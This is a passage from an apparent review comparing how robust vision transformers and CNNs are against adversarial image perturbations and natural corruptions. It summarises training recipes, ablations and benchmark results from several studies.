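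Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, made a similarly uneven comparison. Their ViTs had 49 to 304 million weights and were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while their ResNet-50 had 23 million and was trained only on ImageNet. They concluded that transformers are more robust, but their results vary with the attack. Under PGD with a perturbation budget of 1/255, the ResNets did better than a ViT with nearly four times as many weights. They left out adversarial training because they could not make that comparison fair.

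*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) was the most careful of the early studies and made the most cautious claim. It trained both designs on the same three datasets, with ResNets ranging from 23 to 965 million weights, and found ViTs "at least as robust" as ResNets when the training dataset was large enough. Which design was more robust could still depend on the attack. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the ResNets held up better against a single-step gradient attack and the ViTs held up better against PGD.

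### Two networks of similar size and accuracy

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compares ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with DeiT-S, which has about 22 million. DeiT is a ViT whose training recipe lets it learn from ImageNet alone. Both networks trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes over the training images) and reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S.

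The recipes still differed at this point. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard rule for turning gradients into weight changes. DeiT-S used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight separately. It also trained on heavily altered pictures, a practice called data augmentation:

- RandAug applies random distortions.
- MixUp blends two pictures, and their labels, into one.
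- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another.

Bai and colleagues kept these for DeiT-S because it overfits badly without them, and later tested how much each one mattered.

Without adversarial training, AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001 left ResNet-50 with 17.8% robust accuracy and DeiT-S with 22.1%. With the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, both fell to 0%. The transformer's lead at the smaller budget has little practical value, because a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, and saving the attacked image would round it away.

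The lead is also much smaller than the 35 points that Shao and colleagues found at the same budget. Training seems to account for much of the difference. Shao and colleagues tested a published version of DeiT-S that had also learned from the outputs of another network. It scored 43.1%, about twice as much as the DeiT-S that Bai and colleagues trained. The gap between these two networks, which have nearly the same design, is larger than the gap between the CNN and the transformer in the controlled comparison.

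### Why DeiT-S first collapsed

Ordinary networks have too little robustness to compare at a perturbation size of 4/255, so Bai and colleagues trained both designs on attacked images. To save computing time, they used a single PGD step per image. This worked for ResNet-50, but DeiT-S reached only about 4% robust accuracy against five steps of PGD.

They blamed the augmentation for making the training pictures too hard for the network to learn from. A picture might already be distorted, blended with another and partly covered before the attack altered it further. They therefore started with weak augmentation and strengthened it over the first ten epochs, for example by raising the strength of the RandAug distortions from 1 to 9. DeiT-S then reached about 44% accuracy against the same attack.

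Training DeiT-S with the CNN's recipe also prevented the collapse, but clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points to 59.9%, and robust accuracy against 100 steps of PGD fell by 8.4 points to 31.9%. The transformer overfits without strong augmentation. SGD also suits it poorly, because the gradients in its attention layers vary widely in size and SGD does not adjust for this.

The transformer's training recipe was no better for the CNN. ResNet-50 collapsed during adversarial training with AdamW, and strong augmentation made its training unstable. However, DeiT-S's activation function did work in ResNet-50.

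### ReLU, GELU and a nine-point difference

ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU. DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth function like SiLU, defined as

$$\text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is below $x$. GELU treats large positive and large negative numbers almost exactly as ReLU does, but the two differ near zero. When an input moves from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of GELU goes from about 0.492 to 0.508.

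Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50 and repeated the adversarial training. All attacks in this table have a budget of 4/255:

| Network | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 38.70% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 44.01% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50% | 43.95% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

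Under AutoAttack, ResNet-50 with ReLU is nine points less accurate than DeiT-S. Replacing ReLU with GELU puts ResNet-50 0.01 points ahead, a difference of five images out of 50,000. The gap between the two standard designs therefore came from the CNN's activation function rather than from the transformer architecture.

To explain the effect, Bai and colleagues cite earlier work that found that jumps in ReLU's gradient weaken adversarial training. Misleading gradients should matter especially when training uses one step, because the attack has no later steps to correct the error. The table is consistent with this explanation. Going from 5 to 100 steps of PGD lowers the ReLU network's accuracy by 6.4 points and the GELU network's by only 3.7, as expected if the ReLU network had trained on weaker attacks. Only the activation function changed in the CNN, so this experiment isolates its effect,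 which the 2024 CIFAR-10 results could not do.

The tie is good evidence that transformers have no general advantage against small perturbations. However, the comparison covers only one pair of networks and one perturbation budget, and an attack that exploits attention might still lower the transformer's score.

### Texture patches

Bai and colleagues also used the Texture Patch Attack, which limits how much of the picture an attacker can change instead of how much each pixel can change. It covers up to 10% of the picture with patches of texture chosen to cause a wrong label. The patches are easy to see, but most of the object remains visible. Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 was 19.7% accurate against four patches, and DeiT-S was 47.7% accurate.

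This looks like a large advantage for attention, which can draw on information from the uncovered parts of the picture. But DeiT-S had also trained with CutMix, so it had seen many pictures with a piece of something else pasted in. Bai and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-50 with each combination of the three augmentations:

| Augmentation for ResNet-50 | Accuracy under four patches |
|---|---|
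| None | 19.7% |
| RandAug | 24.3% |
| MixUp | 31.5% |
| CutMix | 49.1% |
| RandAug and MixUp | 31.7% |
| MixUp and CutMix | 39.8% |
| RandAug and CutMix | 52.4% |
| All three, as for DeiT-S | 48.6% |

The original 28-point gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S came from differences in how their training images were augmented. CutMix alone raises ResNet-50 above DeiT-S. With the same three augmentations the two networks are about level, and with the best pair of augmentations ResNet-50 leads by almost five points. It stays ahead under ten patches, at 34.5% against 28.9%.

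### Corruptions and other natural shifts

The transformer still did better than the CNN on images that nobody had optimised to fool either network. Bai and colleagues tested both on three datasets of such images. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. Stylized-ImageNet removes objects' texture but keeps their overall shape. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that are hard to classify, for instance because something blocks the view.

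Researchers usually report ImageNet-C as a mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

$E_{s,c}$ is the network's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and the denominator is the same sum for AlexNet, an early CNN. A score of 50% means the network makes roughly half as many errors as AlexNet.

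To make the comparison fair, Bai and colleagues tried training ResNet-50 with DeiT-S's full recipe, then searched for the combination of training settings that worked best for it. They settled on SGD with a smoothly decreasing learning rate, RandAug and MixUp.

| Network and recipe | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
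| ResNet-50, DeiT recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

Better training closes part of the gap, but DeiT-S stays ahead on all three collections. The ImageNet-A result deserves the least weight because that collection contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabelled. As Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out, such pictures may be harder for ResNets by design. The other two collections don't have this problem.

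Bai and colleagues then looked for the cause of DeiT-S's lead. In one experiment, they used distillation, training each network on the other's outputs. ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 54.2 with DeiT-S as its teacher, still much worse than the teacher's 48.0. DeiT-S reached 49.3 with ResNet-50 as its teacher, better than the teacher's 55.6. In another experiment, they fed the output of a small ResNet into a small DeiT. This hybrid beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and Stylized-ImageNet but did worse than the pure transformer. Longer training did not remove the lead either. After 300 epochs, DeiT-S had an mCE of 42.8, against 45.8 for a ResNet with twice as many weights and about the same clean accuracy.

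They concluded that the transformer's "self-attention-like" architecture is responsible. The experiments suggest that the architecture matters, because neither the training recipe nor a better teacher made the CNN as robust. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of self-attention, since every comparison swaps in whole transformer blocks, and the pure transformer also cuts the image into patches.

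### The opposite ranking in RobustART

A larger benchmark from the same year, *Robust ART*, appears to contradict both findings. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 well-known architectures on ImageNet under aligned settings and concluded that transformers are more robust to attacks, while CNNs are more robust to natural changes, including those in ImageNet-C.

The results on attacks mostly don't contradict each other. Tang and colleagues ranked networks without adversarial training, and for such networks Bai and colleagues also found the transformer ahead at a tiny budget. The ranking's main measure of robustness against several attacks at once uses a budget of 0.5/255 for ℓ∞ attacks. At 2/255, the ViT-B/16 tested by Tang and colleagues, a transformer with 87 million weights, kept less than 0.1% accuracy. The order can also change with the budget. Under PGD, DeiTs beat ResNeXts,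 a family of CNNs, at 0.5/255 but lose to them at 2/255.

Tang and colleagues also trained a few of the networks on attacked images and report that transformers benefit more. This training lowered clean accuracy by 18.5 points for ResNet-50 and by 6.5 for ViT-B/16. Their result conflicts with the tie between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, but their comparison is less even, because ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many weights as ResNet-50 and they did not give the CNN a smooth activation function. As in the other study, their transformer failed to learn when they combined the full DeiT recipe with standard adversarial training.

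The conflict over natural changes is harder to dismiss. "Aligned" meant that every network got only light augmentation, namely random crops, flips and colour changes. CNNs cope well with this, but transformers do not. ViT-B/16 reached a clean accuracy of just 66.7%, about ten points below ResNet-50. Tang and colleagues report ImageNet-C as 100 minus the mCE, so their figures need converting before they can stand beside the others:

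| Study and training | CNN (mCE) | Transformer (mCE) |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, each network's usual recipe | ResNet-50: 57.9 | DeiT-S: 48.0 |
| Tang and colleagues, light augmentation | ResNet-50: 58.6 | ViT-B/16: 70.0 |
| Tang and colleagues, DeiT recipe | – | ViT-B/16: 58.5 |
| Tang and colleagues, ImageNet-21K first | ResNet-50: 57.3 | ViT-B/16: 49.8 |

The two studies report almost identical results for the CNN, so they conflict only on the transformer. Restoring the DeiT recipe improves ViT-B/16 by 11.5 points, which closes about half of its gap with DeiT-S. The cause of the other half is unclear, though the two transformers differ in size and their training runs may have differed in other ways. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K improves the transformer by 20 points and the CNN by just over one, which puts the transformer clearly ahead within the benchmark's own results.

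Bhojanapalli and colleagues had seen the same pattern. Their ViTs were less robust than ResNets on ImageNet-C when trained on ImageNet alone, but more robust when trained on larger datasets. The most likely interpretation is that transformers handle natural changes better than CNNs when trained on a very large number of images or with strong augmentation, and worse otherwise.

Not all transformers behave alike. Swin limits attention to small windows of the image, which makes it more like a CNN. Tang and colleagues rank it high on natural changes but low against attacks compared with other transformers. Under AutoAttack at 0.001, Shao and colleagues measured 7.9% accuracy for a Swin network, lower than for their ResNet-50 variant.

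### What counts as a fair comparison

These studies disagree partly because they control for different things. Tang and colleagues gave all networks nearly the same training recipe, which put the transformers at a disadvantage. Shao and colleagues defend using ready-made networks, arguing that a single recipe can favour one design, so each network should be tested with the training its designers chose. That is reasonable for someone choosing a network to download, but it cannot show whether the design or the training caused a difference in robustness.

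The objection is weaker against Bai and colleagues' adversarial result than one might expect. They trained their final ResNet-50 and DeiT-S each with a recipe that worked for it, because each model failed with the other's. They also kept model size, training images and budget roughly equal.

*Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that the DeiT recipe improves ResNet-50 considerably, but that ViTs trained with the same recipe are still more robust. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) calls earlier conclusions "mostly misleading", partly because they predate newer CNNs such as ConvNeXt and often rely on the number of weights alone to measure a network's capacity.

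### A CNN without attention overtakes DeiT-S

The most direct test of the self-attention explanation is *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), by a team that included two of the explanation's original proponents. The team trained every network with the same 300-epoch DeiT recipe and added transformer features other than attention to a ResNet.

Wang and colleagues' simplest change was to give one ResNet variant a ViT-style first layer, which reads separate 16×16-pixel patches instead of using overlapping filters. The variant's mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 50.1 to 44.3 and its accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet rose from 10.6% to 17.0%, but its clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Patches of 4×4 pixels gave no such benefit on ImageNet-C.

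They also enlarged the filters in later layers, from 3×3 up to 13×13, so that each could take in more of the image, as attention does. Larger filters generally helped, with smaller gains at the largest sizes. Finally, they removed some of the activation and normalisation layers, since transformer blocks have fewer of them. The effect depended heavily on the details of the design. Keeping only the first of three activation functions in each block raised clean accuracy from 79.6% to 80.7% and improved robustness in one variant, but lowered clean accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8% in another.

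With all three changes, the ResNet overtook DeiT-S on every dataset tested. ImageNet-R contains paintings, embroidery and other renditions of the usual objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

| Collection | DeiT-S | Modified ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Stylized-ImageNet | 16.2% | 18.6% |
| ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 41.9% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.1% | 33.0% |

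The CNN's lead over DeiT-S on ImageNet-C is too small to mean much, but the result shows that a CNN can match the transformer there without self-attention. Bai and colleagues were probably right that the transformer's lead on natural changes came from its architecture, but wrong about which part was essential. These tests contain no deliberate attacks, so they don't show whether the same design changes would also help an adversarially trained CNN.

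## ConvNeXt against ViT after adversarial training on ImageNet

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, so its tie with DeiT-S under ℓ∞ attack did not show how a modern CNN would compare with a transformer. ConvNeXt, published in 2022, is a ResNet redesigned with features from transformers, and with ordinary training it is about as accurate as they are. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained ConvNeXts and ViTs on attacked images while improving the training recipe one step at a time. ConvNeXt was slightly more robust to the kind of attack used in training, but the ViT was slightly more robust to two other kinds, and its lead on those grew with network size.

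### Four changes and what they did

Singh and colleagues mainly compared ConvNeXt-T, which has 28.6 million weights, with ViT-S, which has 22.1 million. Both need about the same amount of computation per image. They trained the networks against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, using two steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. They then ran AutoAttack on the 5,000 ImageNet pictures that RobustBench uses, with separate budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 75 in ℓ1. They had not trained the networks on ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks.

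The starting recipe trained from random weights for 50 epochs, with random crops as the only augmentation. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. All figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ViT-S ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 | 31.8 | 35.5 | 15.1 |
| + convolutional stem | 37.6 | 40.2 | 18.6 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 20.4 |
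| + clean pre-training | 42.2 | 42.4 | 19.7 | 44.3 | 47.1 | 23.2 |
| + heavy augmentation | 47.5 | 47.8 | 24.6 | 44.0 | 47.1 | 25.9 |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

The convolutional stem replaces the ViT's division of the picture into 16×16 patches with four layers of small, overlapping 3×3 filters. Each layer moves its filters two pixels at a time, so the sides of the picture shrink from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and finally 14, which leaves 14×14 = 196 vectors, the same as the number of patches. ConvNeXt also starts by dividing the picture, but into 4×4 patches, so its stem needs only two such layers. The stem increases computation by 8.1% for ViT-S and 2.9% for ConvNeXt-T. Earlier work had found that it makes ordinary ViT training more stable and less sensitive to the choice of optimiser, and Singh and colleagues tested whether it would also help adversarial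 training, which is harder. It raised the ViT's ℓ∞ accuracy by 2.6 points and barely raised ConvNeXt's, but it more than doubled ConvNeXt's ℓ1 accuracy.

Clean pre-training means starting adversarial training from a network already trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, so it adds no new pictures. This makes training easier, because a network starting from random weights has to learn the classes and resist attacks at the same time, and such runs sometimes fail completely. Clean pre-training raised ℓ∞ robustness by 9.9 points for the ViT and 4.6 for ConvNeXt, which fits the transformer's reputation for being hard to train. Pre-training on the much larger ImageNet-21K brought no further benefit.

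Heavy augmentation here means RandAug, MixUp, CutMix and Random Erasing, which blanks out a rectangle of the picture. Bai and colleagues had to phase it in slowly to keep DeiT-S from collapsing, and Singh and colleagues found that ConvNeXt also failed when trained with it from random starting weights. When Singh and colleagues started from a clean pre-trained network instead, they could use heavy augmentation from the first epoch. ConvNeXt gained 5.3 points right away, while the ViT needed longer training on the harder pictures before it gained anything, and then it gained 4.1 points.

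The two networks end with almost the same clean accuracy, 72.7% and 72.5%, and the ℓ∞ gap has shrunk from 5.3 points to 1.4. With 5,000 test pictures, each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so part of the remaining gap may be due to chance. The recipe matters far more than the choice between the two designs, since it adds 12 points to ConvNeXt's score and 16 to the ViT's.

The stronger attack during training explains little of this. Singh and colleagues used two PGD steps, while some earlier teams had used one. When Singh and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt-T for 50 epochs with one step, it still reached 46.4%, compared with 47.5% with two.

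### The same network with and without attention

Singh and colleagues also trained Isotropic ConvNeXt, a design between the two. Like a ViT, it cuts the picture into 16×16 patches and passes them through a stack of identical blocks, but its blocks use convolutions instead of self-attention. Comparing it with ViT-S therefore comes close to testing the effect of self-attention alone.

Without the convolutional stem, ConvNeXt and the ViT have nearly the same ℓ∞ robust accuracy throughout. They start at 31.7% and 31.8%, and ConvNeXt finishes at 44.2% and the ViT at 44.0%. With the stem, the ViT finishes ahead, at 48.1% against 45.9%. Attention therefore adds about two percentage points at most, and only in combination with a convolutional stem. The stem itself adds 4.1 points to the fully trained ViT.

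### Attacks in norms that training never used

Adversarial training at 4/255 in ℓ∞ uses only attacks that change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. An ℓ2 budget of 2 lets an attacker change four values from black to full brightness, or sixteen values by half the range, and an ℓ1 budget of 75 allows 75 values to be changed completely. All of these changes are far outside the ℓ∞ budget. Conversely, changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 6.1 and an ℓ1 size of about 2,360, which are both over budget. None of the three budgets contains another, so resisting every change in one does not guarantee resistance to the changes allowed by the other two.

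A linear score shows what can go wrong. If the score has weights $w_i$, the most that an attacker with budget ε can add to it is

$$\ell_\infty:\ \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| \qquad\quad \ell_2:\ \varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} \qquad\quad \ell_1:\ \varepsilon\,\max_i |w_i|$$

This example leaves aside the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Two scores each have absolute weights that add up to 100. One spreads its weight evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224×224 picture. The other puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 1,000 values and gives the rest zero weight.

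| Budget | Increase, even weights | Increase, concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| ℓ2, 2 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| ℓ1, 75 | 0.05 | 7.5 |

An ℓ∞ attack is equally effective against both scores, so ℓ∞ training does not favor the even one, although an ℓ1 attack is 150 times more effective against the concentrated one. ℓ∞ training may even favor the concentrated one, because in linear models a penalty on the sum of absolute weights tends to leave a few large weights and many zeros. Deep networks are not linear, but they too can depend heavily on a few pixels without an ℓ∞ attack revealing it.

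The ResNet-50 with GELU and the DeiT-S that Bai and colleagues trained were tied in ℓ∞, but DeiT-S did much better when Singh and colleagues tested both networks in the other norms. DeiT-S kept 41.4% accuracy in ℓ2 and 21.8% in ℓ1, while the ResNet-50 kept 18.2% and 3.9%.

That difference disappears when the networks train on ℓ2 attacks directly. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and got 35.6% for a ResNet-50 with GELU and 36.2% for DeiT-S. The CNN can therefore learn to resist ℓ2 attacks about as well as the transformer, but not from ℓ∞ training.

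Not all CNNs share this weakness. ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional stem keeps 48.4% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks and 24.5% against ℓ1 attacks, two points behind the ViT in each. Without that stem, its accuracy falls to 38.0% and 14.9%. The size of the stem's first filters seems to matter. When Singh and colleagues tried several stems on ConvNeXt-T, ℓ2 accuracy rose from 38.8% with 7×7 filters to 44.2% with 5×5 and 47.8% with 3×3, while ℓ∞ accuracy stayed between 46% and 48%. The difference between 5×5 and 3×3 was negligible after clean pre-training of the whole network. They don't know why the stem helps so much in the unseen norms.

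The results are more mixed for larger networks. After 250 epochs, with the stem in both, ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-B in ℓ∞ by 56.1% to 54.7%, but ViT-B leads in ℓ2 by 56.3% to 49.1% and in ℓ1 by 32.1% to 23.3%. The stem can't explain the ℓ1 lead, because in 50-epoch runs it lowered ViT-B's ℓ1 accuracy from 33.1% to 31.2%. Something else about the larger ViTs makes their robustness carry over to other norms, but these experiments don't identify it. The large ViT is clearly the better choice when the attacker's norm is unknown, though ConvNeXt is marginally better if only small ℓ∞ changes are expected.

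A network can be trained on several norms at once, but Singh and colleagues note that this makes it less robust in each norm than training on that norm alone.

The robustness gained from training on natural disturbances can be just as specific to the kind used. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 pictures with either blur or random noise. They call this adversarial training, although they did not optimise the disturbances against the network. Fine-tuning on strong blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3% but hardly changed accuracy on noisy ones, and fine-tuning on noise hardly changed accuracy on blurred ones. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed about the same. The fine-tuned networks settled on the correct class in an earlier layer than the original did, yet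 their internal features responded to blur almost as before. The test used only 1,000 pictures and two kinds of corruption, so the evidence is limited, but it is consistent with the results on unseen norms.

### Recipes for training transformers on attacked images

The ablation leaves a puzzle about augmentation, because a year earlier Debenedetti and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. They worked mostly with XCiT, a transformer whose attention relates feature channels to each other instead of patches. Using the standard transformer recipe, XCiT-S12 reached only 28.7% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, well below a ResNet-50 with GELU. They then searched for better settings by training 32 models on 100 ImageNet classes, and tested the result on the full dataset in three steps:

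1. Raising the attack budget gradually from zero over the first ten epochs brought the score to 29.4%.
2. Dropping the heavy augmentation and keeping only crops, flips and colour changes brought it to 38.8%.
3. Raising weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, from 0.05 to 0.5 brought it to 41.8%.

Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 71.7% to 72.3%. Their explanation is that attacks already make the training pictures hard, so heavy augmentation uses up the network's capacity without making it generalise better. The same recipe raised DeiT-S to 37.9% robust accuracy, about two points more than Bai and colleagues got by phasing in heavy augmentation. It also raised ConvNeXt-T from 0.08% with the standard recipe to 44.4%, higher than both small transformers.

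Gains like these could come from gradient masking, so Debenedetti and colleagues checked for it. As the perturbation budget grew, XCiT-S12's accuracy fell smoothly to about zero at 16/255. After the first two attacks in AutoAttack, the model still classified 2,345 of the 5,000 images correctly. The third attack caused one more misclassification and the black-box attack caused none, as one would expect if the white-box attacks had working gradients.

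The choice of attack matters even when masking isn't obvious. Their largest model, XCiT-L12, was trained with one-step attacks. It beat the medium-sized XCiT under ten steps of PGD, 52.2% to 51.5%, but lost to it under the stronger APGD, 46.1% to 47.6%, so PGD alone would have ranked the two models wrongly. Training XCiT-L12 again with two-step attacks raised its AutoAttack score from 43.8% to 47.6%.

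Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, tested adversarial training recipes on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with perturbations of up to 8/255. They found clean pre-training on ImageNet almost indispensable, as it raised robust accuracy by about 16 points on average. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length before the weights change, mattered even more. Without it, ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. CutMix and MixUp helped, and RandAug hurt.

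The recipes differ as follows:

| Recipe | Starting weights | Augmentation | Optimiser | Further measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | random | heavy, phased in | AdamW | – |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | random | light | AdamW | budget phased in, large weight decay |
| Mo and colleagues | ordinary ImageNet network | CutMix and MixUp | SGD | gradient clipping |
| Singh and colleagues | ordinary ImageNet network | heavy | AdamW | convolutional stem, up to 300 epochs |

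Differences in starting weights probably explain most of the disagreement over augmentation. The two teams that had trouble with heavy augmentation started from random weights, and the two that benefited from at least some augmentation started from a trained network. All four also found some way to make the first epochs easier. Mo and colleagues, for example, randomly block the gradient through some attention layers and remove the perturbation from some patches while generating the training attacks, and phase both out over the first epochs. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.1% to 50.0% for ViT-B and from 34.2% to 49.3% for ConViT-B, a hybrid transformer that had been training badly.

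Some training advice from small datasets doesn't carry over to ImageNet. Mo and colleagues saw no benefit on small datasets from training for 80 epochs instead of 40, but Singh and colleagues found that longer training on ImageNet helped every design. The effect of the training recipe is clearest for ViT-S with its original patches, which is essentially the same network as DeiT-S. It scores 36.6% with the recipe from Bai and colleagues, 37.9% with the one from Debenedetti and colleagues, and 44.0% with the one from Singh and colleagues. About five points of the last score come from training for 300 epochs, two to three times as long as the others.

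### A billion captioned pictures

These networks all trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a ViT-g with a billion weights on DataComp-1B, which has about 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. The largest earlier adversarially trained networks had about 200 million weights.

Captioned pictures have no class labels, so the training needs a different loss. A fixed text encoder from CLIP, a system that matches pictures with descriptions, turns each caption into a list of numbers. The ViT learns to turn each picture into a list that is closer to its own caption's list than to those of the other captions in the batch. The attacker alters the picture to break this match, and the ViT trains on the altered version.

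Running full attacks on billions of full-size pictures would take too much computation, so Wang and colleagues split the training in two. A long first stage uses shrunken pictures and weak attacks, and a short second stage uses full-size pictures and three PGD steps. They tested the idea on a ViT-B with ordinary ImageNet. Shrinking pictures from 224 to 112 pixels a side in the first stage cut the computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding three quarters of the patches instead saved as much computation but lowered accuracy to 46.5%. Without the second stage, the network trained on 112-pixel pictures scored 39.3%.

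For the largest model, the first stage covered 12 billion pictures at only 84 pixels a side, so the ViT saw each one about nine times. It then trained on 38.4 million pictures at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. The table of released models from Wang and colleagues gives 71.0% in ℓ∞, the same figure as the paper, with the budgets that Singh and colleagues used. Next to earlier networks it looks like this:

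| Network | Weights | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 (2020) | 69 million | 68.8% | 38.1% | 22.1% | 4.5% |
| XCiT-L12, Debenedetti and colleagues | 104 million | 73.8% | 47.6% | 49.4% | 23.7% |
| Swin-B (2023) | 88 million | 76.2% | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem, Singh and colleagues | 89 million | 75.2% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ViT-g, Wang and colleagues | about 1 billion | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

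Wang and colleagues put their lead over the previous record at 11.4 points, which places that record at 59.6%. Their leads are larger against ℓ2 attacks (14.2 points) and ℓ1 attacks (12.9 points), although ViT-g trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. Higher resolution might explain part of this. If the test images were 336 pixels a side, like those in the last stage of training, an ℓ2 budget of 2 would be spread over 2.25 times as many pixel values as at 224.

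Resolution also affects ℓ∞ scores. Singh and colleagues were surprised that enlarging the test pictures from 224 to 256 pixels raised ConvNeXt-B's score from 56.1% to 57.3% without retraining, because a larger picture gives an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change. That gain is small next to the record's 11 points, and the rest must come from more pictures, a larger network, the captions and longer training. The headline score can't separate these effects. It also doesn't show that a transformer was necessary, because the work concentrates on ViTs and includes no CNN of the same size trained on the same pictures.

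### Why WideResNets led on small datasets

For years WideResNets held the top places on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, while transformers did well on ImageNet. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, took this as a sign that transformers need more data because they lack a CNN's built-in assumptions about images. A ViT trained on only 50,000 pictures would memorise them.

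To test this, they trained ViTs with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic pictures from a diffusion model, using patches of 2×2 pixels to suit the tiny images. Varying the share of synthetic pictures for the ViT-B gave these results after 1,000 epochs:

| Synthetic share | Clean | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
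| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The low clean accuracy in the first row is consistent with the network having memorised its training set. Adding synthetic pictures raises robust accuracy by 17 points. WideResNets also gain from them, but the order of the two designs changes, which supports the data account. In Mo and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR-10's own pictures, a WideResNet scored 51.3% under AutoAttack and a ViT-B 49.1%, even though the ViT had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues report that, with 50 million synthetic pictures and 2,000 epochs of training each, the ViT-B scored 71.31% and the WideResNet-70-16 from 2023, which has three times as many weights, scored 70.69%.

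A lead of 0.62 points is 62 pictures out of 10,000. Changing TRADES's β from 2 to 6 moved the ViT's score by about as much, and the ViT was trained with its own β and its own optimiser, Lion. The optimiser doesn't explain the result, since a smaller WideResNet gained only 0.1 points from it. Still, the equal-length runs are best read as a tie, in which the ViT used 44% less arithmetic per picture.

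The larger ViT-L has a clearer lead. After 10,000 epochs it reached about 75% robust accuracy (74.97% in the text and 74.94% in the results table) and 95.8% clean accuracy. The best WideResNet, from Bartoldson and colleagues, reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy after equally long training on better and more varied synthetic images. So a transformer can lead on CIFAR-10 once it has enough images, and the old ranking did not arise because transformers are fundamentally unsuited to small images.

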